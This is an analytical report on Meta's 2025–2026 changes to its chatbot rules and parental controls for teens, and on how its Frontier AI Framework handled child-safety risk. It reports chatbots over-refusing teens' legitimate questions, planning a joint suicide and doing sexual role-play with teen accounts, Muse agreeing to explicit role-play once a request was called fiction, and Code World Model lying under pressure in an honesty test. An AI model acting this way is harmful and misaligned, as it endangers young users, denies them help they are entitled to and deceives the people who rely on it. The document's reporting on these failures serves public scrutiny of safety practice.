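Meta first deleted the passages that allowed romantic conversation with children, after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. Over the next fourteen months, it wrote stricter rules, retrained its chatbots, removed teens' access to AI characters, and gave parents new ways to supervise the AI features teens could still use.

| Date | Change | What it affected | Main limit |
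|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Deleted the passages on romance with children | Rules | Meta declined to show Reuters the revised text |
| Late August 2025 | Retrained chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teens; restricted their choice of characters | Model and access | Meta called the changes interim |
| September 2025 (reported) | Barred romantic role-play with minors in guidelines for contractors | Rules | Known only through a leak |
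| October 2025 | Announced parental controls over characters and a standard based on film ratings | Oversight by parents; model | No off switch for Meta AI |
| January 2026 | Suspended teens' access to characters | Access | Meta AI stayed available |
| April 2026 | Showed parents the topics of teens' chats with Meta AI | Oversight by parents | Broad topics only |
| July 2026 | Added alerts about self-harm and a stricter content setting | Oversight by parents; model | No alerts about romance |
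| October 2026 | Extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app | Oversight by parents | A parent has to turn it on |

### The rulebook

Removing the permission for romantic answers to a high-school student did not by itself prohibit them. A grader would no longer find an example marked acceptable, but might not find one marked unacceptable either. Meta said its policies already banned sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but Ars Technica's *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* pointed out that users could only guess how the company now defined that phrase.

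At the end of September 2025, Business Insider obtained clearer guidelines, which contractors were using to train the chatbots. According to TechBriefly (2025), the guidelines barred content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also prohibited the chatbots from giving minors advice about intimacy, and from engaging in romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one.

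This improves on the leaked rules because it forbids even mild romantic role-play with a minor. The ban on playing a minor also applies when an adult wants a fictional teenage partner, a use that Meta's child safety staff had objected to in early 2024.

The rule still depends on knowing that the user is a minor, and a contractor reading a conversation may not be able to tell unless the user mentions an age or a school. Business Insider published an excerpt of the guidelines, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, so the public again learned about Meta's rules for children from a leak.

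### How the chatbots answer teens

On 29 August 2025, two weeks after the first Reuters story, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to engage with teens on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance. When these subjects came up, the chatbots were supposed to direct teens to professional support, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway called the changes interim. She acknowledged to Zeff (2025), in *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*, that the chatbots could previously discuss all of these subjects with teens in ways Meta considered appropriate.

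That is hard to reconcile with Meta's first statement, which called the passages on children an error. Otway may have been referring only to mild romantic conversations, but the leaked rules were also meant to allow only mild ones.

Meta's software has to treat teens' accounts differently from adults' for the retraining to affect only teens. It had already begun to do this that spring.

In October 2025 Meta added a standard inspired by film ratings. Mosseri and Wang wrote that Meta's AIs should not give teens answers that would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over. Meta introduced the standard first in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It later added a note saying that it had not worked with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American film ratings, and that its moderation systems were not the same as a ratings board.

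Parents know film ratings, and the comparison gives graders some idea of how to handle swearing or dangerous stunts. It is less useful for romance, because a film for 13-year-olds can show two people falling in love without either of them talking to the viewer, as a chatbot does. Meta therefore needs a separate rule on romance. According to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company trains Meta AI not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teens.

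Common Sense Media found that Meta AI often answered teens looking for healthy support with "Sorry, I can't help", yet engaged with them when they described harmful behaviour. It also refused legitimate questions about friendships and growing up. Training a chatbot to avoid more subjects could easily make it refuse more requests like these.

Meta seems to have noticed that some of its chatbot's refusals were unhelpful. By July 2026 it had asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teen mental health to review answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta said it was using their feedback to make the chatbot acknowledge a teen's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. In the same announcement, it extended Instagram's Limited Content setting to Meta AI. If parents choose this setting, the chatbot declines a broader range of prompts, which may suit a younger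 teen but risks bringing back some of the unhelpful refusals.

### The suspension of AI characters

The interim changes of August 2025 also blocked teens from using characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" and limited them to ones about education and creativity. By October, Meta was describing the permitted subjects as education, sports and hobbies. The restriction removed the characters that most obviously invited romance, but a teen could still try to start a romantic conversation with a homework tutor, so Meta had to rely on the tutor's training to prevent it.

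On 17 October Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teens' one-on-one chats with characters, block individual characters and see what their teens discussed with the characters. The option to turn off chats would not apply to the assistant (Fortune, 2025), so it was narrower than the one employees had reportedly sought in early 2024. Meta planned to introduce the controls on Instagram first, early the next year.

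Meta suspended the characters before it had delivered the switch. On 23 January 2026 it announced that teens everywhere would lose access in the coming weeks, until a new version with the parental controls was ready. It presented the pause as product development. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children, and that Character.AI had announced a ban on teens the previous autumn.

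Meta's explanation is a little thin. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters would stick to education, sport and hobbies, but Meta had said in October that the characters open to teens were already limited to such subjects. If that restriction was working, it is unclear why teens had to lose the old characters while Meta built the new ones. Meta may have doubted that it was working, or may have wanted to go into the trial without the product, but there is no public evidence to show which.

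Teens do not appear to have regained access. *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a Meta help page current in June 2026, says that teens can chat only with Meta AI and that Meta has removed the ways into AI Studio for users under 18. Meta's July announcement concerned only Meta AI, and there was no sign of a relaunch by early December.

This change probably did more than any other to prevent romantic conversations between teens and characters. It does not rely on a grader's judgement or on a parent, and teens cannot get around it with a prompt if the app will not open the character. But they can still use the assistant, which had also engaged in sexual role-play with teen accounts in The Wall Street Journal's tests.

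### What parents can see and control

Meta delivered the first of its promised tools in April 2026. Parents who supervise a teen's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram can see which topics the teen has raised with Meta AI in that app over the past seven days. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) names the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil as the first countries to get the tool, with others to follow within weeks. Parents see a topic even if the chatbot declined to answer, and teens can see the same list.

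A parent could learn very little about a romantic conversation from the list. It has at most ten entries, drawn from broad topics, and leaves out both the teen's messages and the chatbot's replies. "Relationships", for example, covers couples, families, friendships and interactions with AI, and a parent who taps on it sees every subtopic, not just the one the teen raised. In one of Meta's examples, "Relationships" appears after a teen asks how to help a friend with difficult siblings. The same entry might well appear after a teen tries to start a romance with the chatbot.

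This vagueness serves a purpose, because a teenager who wants to ask about sexuality or an unhappy home may have good reason not to want a parent to read the question. Meta suggests that parents use the topics to start a conversation, and its help page gives them questions to ask. That is sensible advice, but it means the tool is not designed to alert parents when the chatbot responds inappropriately.

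In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts for conversations in which a teen may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. A dedicated AI system flags these conversations, a person reviews each one, and Meta notifies the supervising parent if the reviewer thinks an alert is warranted. Meta sends an alert even when the teen's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some will be false alarms. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised them to supervising parents elsewhere by the end of the year. It was also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seemed to be at imminent risk.

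Human review should catch some of the software's mistakes, but it also means a stranger reads a distressed teenager's messages. The alerts do not cover romantic or sexual conversations, so a parent would get no alert if Meta AI gave a 14-year-old the kind of answer the leaked rules allowed.

On 5 October 2026 Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can also see topics and switch a teen to Limited Content. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the expansion as global. Before this change, a teen could have avoided supervision by moving a conversation from Instagram to the app.

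All of these tools require a parent to turn on supervision, which Meta has described as starting once parent and teen both agree to it. The company reported in April that the number of supervised teens in the United States had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number, so the share of teens under supervision may still be small.

Meta announced similar alerts for Instagram searches about self-harm in February 2026. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, responded in Fortune (2026) that Meta should not market a product to teens if it is safe only when parents step in. Golin is right that supervision can't be the main protection, because many of the teens who most need help have parents who never set it up. Supervision is a reasonable addition if the default version is already safe, so the case for Meta's approach depends largely on how well it has retrained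 the chatbot.

Unsupervised teens can still report a chatbot's message. Andy Stone told Ars Technica that this works the same way as reporting a message from a person. The site doubted that many children would do it, and quoted the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar in support.

### How Meta decides who is a teen

Meta's protections for teens apply only to accounts that it treats as belonging to teens. Meta first uses the birthday a user gives. Because teens can lie about their age, it also uses software to predict which users who say they are adults are under 18, and applies the teen restrictions to them too. The pause on characters covers both groups.

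Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* describes some of the company's methods, which include estimating age from a person's activity, reviewing reports from other users, and running a check when someone tries to change a birthday from under 18 to over 18. A 15-year-old who follows classmates and gets birthday messages from them is presumably fairly easy to spot, but the software has much less evidence of age if the teen opens a second account with an adult birthday and uses it mainly to talk to a chatbot.

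When Meta announced the pause, it gave no estimate of how many teens the software misses. In August 2026 the company promised to strengthen the technology and argued that app stores should supply verified ages, because teens use many apps. That would help every developer but would also shift some of the work and blame to Apple and Google.

Children under 13 are in a worse position than teens because Meta has no version of the chatbot for them. An eight-year-old on Instagram has almost certainly given a false age, so Meta may be treating the account as a teen's or an adult's.

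Users who state their age in the chat are another hard case. In April 2025, Meta AI still often allowed sexual fantasies with users who said they were underage. The contractor guidelines reported in September 2025 prohibit romantic role-play with a minor, so a grader should mark such an answer down when the user has said "I'm 14", whatever birthday is on the account. Testing whether the chatbot now reliably stops at that point would be especially useful, because it would show how well teens are protected when age detection fails.

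### Tests with teen accounts

Common Sense Media's assessment is the most detailed independent account of how the chatbots treated teens around the time of the leak. Its testers also found that Meta AI took part in planning a joint suicide, illegal drug use and cyberbullying campaigns against other students, and that it missed clear signs of self-harm. It stored details such as extreme weight-loss goals and brought them up again, which could keep a vulnerable user returning to the same thoughts.

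The Washington Post reported similar behaviour that August. According to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*, a chatbot planned a joint suicide with a teen account and raised the plan again in later conversations. Meta responded with the interim retraining, which it called new "guardrails as an extra precaution".

These findings are a baseline for Meta's changes and can't show whether the changes worked. The Post published its findings before Meta announced the retraining, and Common Sense Media must have tested before the January 2026 pause, because its testers could still reach characters from teen accounts. The findings also show what kinds of failure occurred, but not how often. To measure progress, a tester would need to send the same few hundred prompts from teen accounts before and after a change and count the bad answers each time. The prompts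 would have to include long conversations, because the Journal's testers had often got past a first refusal.

### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

Meta had paid for much larger tests of other companies' chatbots. In June 2026 WIRED reported on a project, internally called Cannes, run by a Meta contractor called Covalen. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report, *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*, hundreds of contractors created dummy accounts for under-18s, sent prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, and logged the replies in spreadsheets. They designed the prompts to draw out answers that the chatbots are supposed to refuse. The three companies did not know about the testing.

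One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED reviewed one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 (about 6 per cent) involved sex or romance. In one prompt, the contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. The project was still active on 21 April 2026.

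Meta called the work responsible, industry-standard safety testing and denied using the replies to train its own models. The Decoder reports that the documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the data. A Covalen document described the project as producing "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed sample prompts and told WIRED that a months-long effort of this size, with dummy accounts posing as children, went beyond what the industry usually considers standard.

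Comparing chatbots is a legitimate way to find out what good behaviour looks like, and journalists and nonprofits also pose as teens. The secrecy is easier to criticise, because if Meta found that a rival's chatbot was responding dangerously to a suicidal child, the rival needed to know. The work may also have harmed the contractors. One former worker described seeing "a lot of things I wish I hadn't".

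The project also shows that Meta had the people and the method to measure how chatbots respond to teens. Its contractors were testing rival chatbots with prompts written as if by minors in the same month that Meta deleted the rule allowing its own chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. If Meta ran the same prompts through Meta AI, it could publish the failure rates by subject and date, so that parents would not have to rely on its assurances.

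### Sexual role-play by Muse

404 Media reported in November 2026 on sexual role-play by Muse, an AI agent that Meta had released in the United States and Canada that September. The test involved only adults. Vanniall, an adult performer, posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at an adult convention. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) reports that Muse first refused to play a version of Vanniall who never said no, and that it would not treat her professional work as consent. It then agreed to create a "fictional" character indistinguishable from her and built an explicit role-play in which it escalated every advance. Vanniall had based part of the scenario on a real encounter with a fan who would not let go of her.

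The article suggests that a model trained to refuse something can still comply when the user calls it fiction. It is not evidence that Muse has sexual conversations with minors, and Meta allows such conversations with adults.

Minors' safety on Muse depends heavily on keeping them out. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* notes that Meta officially presents it as a productivity assistant for people aged 18 and over. Child safety campaigners told the site that its toy-like design, and a planned keychain version called Muse Charm, create severe risks for children and teenagers. Their concern is plausible, because Meta has spent a year taking characters away from teens, and a curious 14-year-old might claim to be 18 to get a cuddly companion that can talk about sex.

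### What outsiders can check

The pause on characters for teens is the easiest change to verify. Anyone can register an account with a teen's birthday and see whether characters appear, and a journalist would probably notice within days if Meta brought them back. The supervision tools are nearly as easy to check with two linked accounts, although testing the self-harm alerts would mean faking crisis messages that a human reviewer would then have to read.

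Outsiders can test the chatbot's behaviour, but Meta can retrain the model or adjust a filter without telling anyone, so a good result in March may not hold in September. The accuracy of age detection is even harder to judge, because a researcher can't imitate years of a teenager's activity on Instagram and only Meta can compare its predictions with what it later learns about users' ages.

The rules are the hardest part for outsiders to inspect. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised standards, and the excerpt that Business Insider obtained shows what some contractors were told in 2025, which may have changed since. A tester who gets a romantic answer on a teen account therefore can't tell whether the model broke Meta's rule or followed one that nobody outside has seen. Testers could check this against a model spec if Meta published one.

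Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general, announced in August 2026 and subject to court approval, may lead to some independent checking. Meta (2026) agreed to strengthen age detection and let an auditor test its compliance every year for five years. The announcement lists no measure specifically about chatbots, but Meta did commit to keeping teens in the 13+ content setting by default. Meta applies that setting to Meta AI, so an auditor could reasonably ask to test the chatbot too.

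## Why did the Frontier AI Framework have nothing to say about these rules?

Meta made these changes through its content rules, product settings and tools for parents. The Frontier AI Framework, which was six months old when the rules leaked, played no visible part in the changes. One reason is that Meta wrote the framework about weapons and hacking. Another is that Meta built it to measure how much a model could help someone carry out an attack, and a chatbot that flirts with a 14-year-old isn't giving that kind of help.

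Version 1.1 of the framework, which Meta adopted in February 2025, is detailed enough that a reader can check the rule on romantic conversation against each step and see where the rule falls outside its scope.

### The six outcomes

Meta named six catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological (CB) weapons:

- **Cyber 1:** an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.
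- **Cyber 2:** an AI system finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them.
- **Cyber 3:** automated, long-running fraud and scams cause widespread economic damage to individuals or companies.
- **CB 1:** people with low or moderate skill obtain known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact.
- **CB 2:** highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons as capable as known ones.
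- **CB 3:** highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, says that putting these areas first would help "protect national security while promoting innovation". Much of it defends Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. That practice helps explain the choice of areas. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that developers can't recall copies of published weights or make sure that they all receive safety updates. A company that publishes weights therefore has to catch a dangerous model before release, whereas Meta can correct a chatbot inside Instagram later because it still controls it.

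Meta also noted that the six outcomes did not reflect what its models could do at the time. The framework was a plan for abilities that future models might have, but the chatbots could already hold romantic conversations with children.

### Is a content rule something the framework covers?

The framework applies to models and systems, and to Meta's decisions to develop and release them. A sentence in a rulebook is neither, and that alone may seem to put the permission for romantic conversation outside the framework's scope.

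But Meta's definitions bring the rule closer to the framework's scope. Meta counted fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, as part of development, and contractors used the Content Risk Standards for that training. Meta also counted putting a model into its own products as release. So a chatbot that contractors trained under the rule and Meta then put into Instagram resulted from two decisions that the framework governs, one about development and one about release. Meta wrote that it would often evaluate a model as part of a larger system, which could include a character's instructions and the filters around it.

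The better objection is that a content rule could change after Meta had finished testing the model. Meta planned to test a model early in training, again as training ended, and before release. Months later, policy staff could loosen a rule and contractors could retrain the chatbot to match, without anyone proposing a new model. Version 1.1 does not require a new assessment when that happens. An assessment could therefore reveal the rule only through the chatbot's behaviour, and only if somebody tested for that behaviour at the right time. This makes the framework a poor way to catch a bad content rule, though it could still catch one.

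### Were the chatbots running on frontier models?

Meta's framework defines frontier AI in two slightly different ways. The introduction covers forthcoming models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The appendix covers only models that exceed those abilities, so it would exclude a new model that only matched them.

AI Studio launched in 2024 running on Llama 3.1, which falls outside both definitions because it was already out when Meta adopted the framework. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is more likely to have run the chatbots by the time of the leak, and it is harder to classify. Meta promotes it as "industry-leading". Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI, quotes Meta's claim that the larger version, Llama 4 Maverick, beat "comparable models like GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0" on several kinds of benchmark. But GPT-4o was almost a year old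 by then, so beating it did not put Maverick ahead of the most advanced models. Under the stricter definition, Meta could have argued that none of its chatbots ran on frontier AI.

In practice, Meta applied the framework more broadly than that. It used the framework's thresholds to rate Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about computer code. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, rates it as moderate, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the full test results. Having rated a small coding model, Meta would have had little excuse for leaving out the model that answered teenagers' messages. The word "frontier" gave Meta a technical argument for excluding that model, but it probably was not the reason the framework did not cover the chatbots' behaviour.

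### The four criteria

Meta included a risk in the framework only if the risk was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

The rule fairly comfortably meets the framework's criterion for a plausible risk, which required a causal path to the catastrophic outcome and at least one scenario along the way that testers could simulate. The Wall Street Journal's testers had already simulated romantic conversations with minors. It's also easy to describe how such conversations could lead to serious harm. A lonely teenager could come to depend on a companion that professes love, keep the relationship secret, and withdraw from people who could help. Testers can simulate only the beginning of this, because it would be unethical to expose children to months of romantic conversation to measure the damage. But Meta accepted a similar limit for biological weapons. Its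 experts wrote questions about laboratory work with less harmful organisms that resemble the dangerous ones, so nobody had to make a weapon.

It is much less clear whether the harm is catastrophic. To count as catastrophic, Meta required effects to be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, and its appendix added that they would fall on humanity. The case for including romantic chatbots rests on how many children they could harm. If, purely for illustration, ten million teenagers used Meta's chatbots, one in twenty had romantic conversations with them, and one in a hundred of those suffered serious, lasting harm, that would be 5,000 children.

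The objection is that the last figure is a guess. If only one in ten thousand came to lasting harm, the total would be 50, which is terrible but not what most people mean by a catastrophe. Most teenagers who flirt with a chatbot may well be fine. Even a good estimate would not have settled the question, because the framework sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. This vagueness is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve received less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

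A risk is net new only if existing tools and resources can't produce the outcome at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same actors. Replika and Character.AI already offered companions, and adults have always been able to groom children, so Meta could say that its chatbots added nothing new. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the best argument for such a criterion. It describes a broad consensus that the risk of open models should be judged by how much a release adds to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding one more does little good.

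That reasoning is weaker for a chatbot that teenagers find in their inbox without seeking it out. Meta's own wording about scale and cost also supports inclusion, because no group of human groomers could hold private conversations with millions of teenagers at once for almost nothing. Whether the rule passes depends on how one describes the outcome. "Romantic conversation between a chatbot and a minor" was not new in 2025, but "romantic conversation available in the inbox of nearly every teenager on Instagram" arguably was.

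The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the hardest for the rule to meet. The harm from a companion chatbot builds up over weeks, and Meta had ways to stop it, as its changes after the leak showed. It would have no such chance after a pathogen was released or company secrets were stolen. However, retraining a chatbot only prevents further harm, and can't undo a teenager's year of isolation or a death. Some cases would therefore meet the requirement if "remediate" refers to the victim, but Meta probably meant something closer to fixing the product, which the rule's harms don't rule out. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the Frontier AI Framework in 2026, acknowledges that harms that unfold gradually may not meet the criteria.

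Meta did not explain how it had applied the criteria to the risks it left out. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10 per cent for justifying its exclusions, because readers have to work out which criterion each missing risk failed. Their examples of missing risks were nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control over AI, and AI that does AI research. They did not mention harm to children, although they published four months after the leak. Like Meta, they evidently thought that frontier risk had little to do with companion chatbots.

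### Who is the threat actor?

If Meta had read all four criteria generously and decided that the harm met them, its staff would then have had to write a threat scenario, which Meta defined as a description of how different threat actors might achieve a catastrophic outcome. A threat actor is someone who uses the model to do damage, such as a criminal gang or a hostile state.

When a chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old, it is hard to say who is misusing it. The teenager is the person at risk, and no predatory adult need be involved. The chatbot produces the words, but version 1.1 of the framework has no scenario in which an AI system does harm without someone misusing it. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, criticised the framework in February 2025 for dealing only with misuse. The group was concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but the criticism applies just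 as well to companion chatbots.

That leaves Meta, whose staff approved the rule. Evelyn Douek drew a distinction for Reuters between hosting troubling speech and producing it. The framework deals with what outsiders might do with Meta's models, but here the harm came from Meta's own product behaving as its rules allowed.

The next test is whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which Meta defined to mean that the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". A romantic conversation with Meta AI meets the literal definition, since it can't happen without the model that runs Meta AI. But Meta could train a different model under the same rule and get much the same conversation, so no particular model is essential. The Center for AI Policy found it unclear how to interpret "uniquely", and whether the chatbot case passes the test depends on that interpretation.

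A deeper problem is that Meta's initial tests measure a model's abilities, while what went wrong concerned its tendencies. The tests look for abilities that an attacker would need, and if a model lacks them, testers can stop worrying about that kind of attack. This works for rare and difficult skills, but any competent chatbot can produce romantic dialogue, including one that never does so with a child. Testing for that ability therefore can't show whether a chatbot will flirt with a user who seems to be 14.

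### What the threshold table orders

Meta could train two versions of the same model, one to decline romance with anyone who appears to be a minor and the other to follow the leaked rules. If both knew the same biology and were equally skilled at hacking, and neither gave an attacker significant help with any of Meta's scenarios, both would be at the framework's moderate level, for which Meta's measure is "Release".

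For a moderate-risk model, "release" is more a permission than an order. Meta wrote that further safeguards would depend on test results and on how it planned to release the model, so staff could demand protections for teens first, but nothing in the table required them to. The chatbot's behavior with children would not have mattered at the other risk levels either. If the model had been dangerously good at biology, Meta would have held it back even if the chatbot behaved well with children.

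The report on Code World Model shows how Meta arrived at a moderate rating. Meta compared the model with three others that anyone could already download, including Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took over any of the ten practice machines Meta tested them on. In biology and chemistry, Code World Model mostly scored about the same as the others or lower. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks, and published the weights.

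The same report describes a test in which Meta ran about 1,000 scenarios that pressured a model to lie. When users could see only its final answers, Code World Model was honest about 45 per cent of the time by Meta's preferred measure, compared with about 87 per cent for the best of the other models. Meta described the gap openly and tried instructions that improved the score. The result did not affect the rating, because poor honesty does not give anyone significant help with a cyber or biological attack. A test of how the model treated children would not have affected the rating either, for the same reason.

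The honesty test shows that Meta's safety staff were interested in models' tendencies as well as their abilities. They called this work preliminary and left out their results on power-seeking because they thought the research was too immature to interpret. Measuring whether a chatbot flirts with a supposed 14-year-old is much simpler, and Meta already had contractors running that sort of test on rival chatbots.

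### The comparison with scams

Cyber 3, the outcome about fraud, is evidence that the framework covered more than sudden, spectacular disasters. Its threat scenario is an AI system that runs scams from start to finish. Meta gave the example of "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends or romances someone, often for weeks or months, and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Meta listed "grooming" among the steps that the AI would automate. Each victim loses money separately, and the damage is catastrophic only in total.

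So Meta had already accepted that software could form false relationships with a great many people, and that the combined harm could be catastrophic. Scams, like romantic chats, fit some of the framework's criteria poorly. They are slow, and banks can sometimes stop a transfer or recover the money. Mass fraud was not new either. Documents that Reuters obtained contain Meta's own estimate that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day, according to The Pulitzer Prizes. Cyber 3 can count as net new only because Meta's scenario requires the AI to run the scams for much less than criminals charge on the black market. Meta could have written an outcome about companions and minors in the same way, with a scale and cost that no human could match.

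One reason to treat the two differently is that money is easier to add up than distress, and fraud leaves bank records. The bigger reason is that a scammer is a criminal who misuses the model. Thongbue Wongbandue's exchange with Big sis Billie resembled a romance scam, but nobody was trying to take his money, and the chatbot was acting within Meta's rules. The exchange would not have counted under Cyber 3, however many people had similar conversations.

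The fraud outcome therefore undermines the argument that Meta had to exclude harm to children because that harm is gradual and spread over many victims. Meta was flexible on both points when the harm was economic and caused by outsiders.

Meta did not necessarily test for every outcome on the list, either. Its report on Code World Model describes tests for Cyber 1, Cyber 2, CB 1 and CB 2, but none for the scam outcome. That may have been reasonable for a coding model, since running scams takes long-term planning and the ability to use websites. Still, a new entry on the list might not have led Meta to look for the problem.

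### Child safety in the Llama 4 model card

Two months after it published the framework, Meta released Llama 4 with a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), which covers both Scout and the larger Maverick, names child safety as one of three "critical risk areas". The other two, weapons materials and cyberattacks, largely match the subjects of the framework.

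According to the card, Meta began by filtering the training data. Once it had trained the model, a team of experts assessed its ability to produce outputs that "result[ed] in Child Safety risks". Meta used their findings to guide further fine-tuning and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers. It also extended its child-safety benchmarks to cover prompts with several images and prompts in more languages.

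The card does not define a child-safety risk, give the number of prompts, or report a result. On cyberattacks, by contrast, Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not introduce risks that could plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. It is unclear from the card whether the child-safety experts ever posed as a teenager who wanted a romantic partner, or whether they concentrated on requests for abuse material. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Child exploitation was among Maverick's best areas in Promptfoo's automated tests, which is reassuring about some kinds of request but is weak evidence of how a companion built on the model would answer a 14-year-old looking for romance.

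The word "critical" also means something different in each document. In the model card it marks a subject that gets extra attention, while in the framework it is the level of risk at which Meta stops development. Meta had experts testing for child safety, but it had not published any result that would require it to hold a model back.

Meta left much of the responsibility to whoever built a product on the model. It said developers were in the "driver seat", "defining their own policies", and advised them to test their applications in context. This is sensible for a model that thousands of companies might use for different purposes, but for Instagram's chatbots the developer was Meta, and its policy was the Content Risk Standards. The card also describes efforts to make Llama 4 refuse less often and sound less preachy, and its sample instructions ask for a "companionable" model that never lectures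 people. Many adults would welcome that, but it made a product for teenagers depend more heavily on the rules Meta added on top.

### "One component"

The framework already contains Meta's answer to the charge of a gap, because Meta described it there as "one component of our wider AI governance program". The Llama 4 card supports this by describing child-safety testing that the framework did not require.

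But this defence depends on the other components, and the one that dealt most directly with chatbots' conversations with children, the Content Risk Standards, permitted romance. Outsiders could read the framework and criticise it within days, but they had no access to the Standards, so the "one component" defence in effect required the public to trust a document it could not see.

The components were not entirely separate, either. Before releasing a frontier model, Meta planned to have staff from areas such as engineering, product management, compliance, legal and policy assess its known risks. A leadership team would take the results into account in its decision. Version 1.1 does not limit that assessment to weapons and hacking, so a reviewer could have raised the chatbots' behaviour with minors. That objection would have carried less weight than a bad result in biology, though, because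 only the six outcomes could push a model above moderate risk. Below the critical level, Meta said it would consider a model's benefits as well as its risks. The framework had no threshold for harm to children, so the leadership team would have weighed that concern alongside the model's benefits.

The reviewers also probably would not have objected, because the risk assessment would have involved some of the same departments that had approved the Content Risk Standards.

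### Would a child-safety category have caught the rule?

Two exclusions were decisive. Meta limited its thresholds to cyber, chemical and biological outcomes, so harm to children could not raise a model's rating. It also based those thresholds on how much a model helps a threat actor, so harmful behavior by Meta's own chatbot could not count. The definition of "frontier" and the focus on models rather than rulebooks were smaller obstacles, which Meta could have overcome by interpreting its own text broadly. The criteria on catastrophe and remedy gave Meta a defensible reason to leave children out, but Cyber 3 suggests that it could have included them.

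Adding child safety to the framework's list of risks would probably have achieved little if Meta had kept the same method. Its staff would most likely have written a scenario about a predator who uses AI to groom children or produce abuse material, and testers would have asked whether the model helped that person significantly more than existing tools do. These dangers are serious and worth testing for, but a model could pass every such test and still tell an eight-year-old how beautiful they are.

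The Llama 4 card publicly listed child safety as a critical risk area from April 2025, with experts assigned to it, but Meta's rulebook still permitted romantic conversation until August. Either the experts did not test for romantic conversation, or they did and their testing did not change the rule.

A wider search for risks might have helped. Meta promised periodic workshops where experts would look for new catastrophic outcomes, possibly in entirely new areas. Stelling and colleagues still gave it zero for open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. That seems a little harsh given the workshops, but it is useful to distinguish discussing what a model might do from testing it. A tester who opened Instagram as a 13-year-old and chatted with the model for an hour could have seen how it behaved.

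Even that tester would have needed some way to decide which answers were unacceptable. A child-safety test graded against the Content Risk Standards, the obvious source, would have passed the conversations it was supposed to find. To catch the rule, Meta would have had to judge the chatbot by a standard that the people who wrote the rules did not control, and to repeat the test whenever the rules changed.

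## Did the 2026 rewrite of the framework change the answer?

On 7 April 2026, almost eight months after the rulebook leaked, Meta replaced the Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's announcement the next day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The rewrite removed several obstacles that had kept the chatbots' treatment of children out of the framework, but harm to children still cannot raise a model's risk rating.

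| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main standard | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Measure at high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Measure at critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
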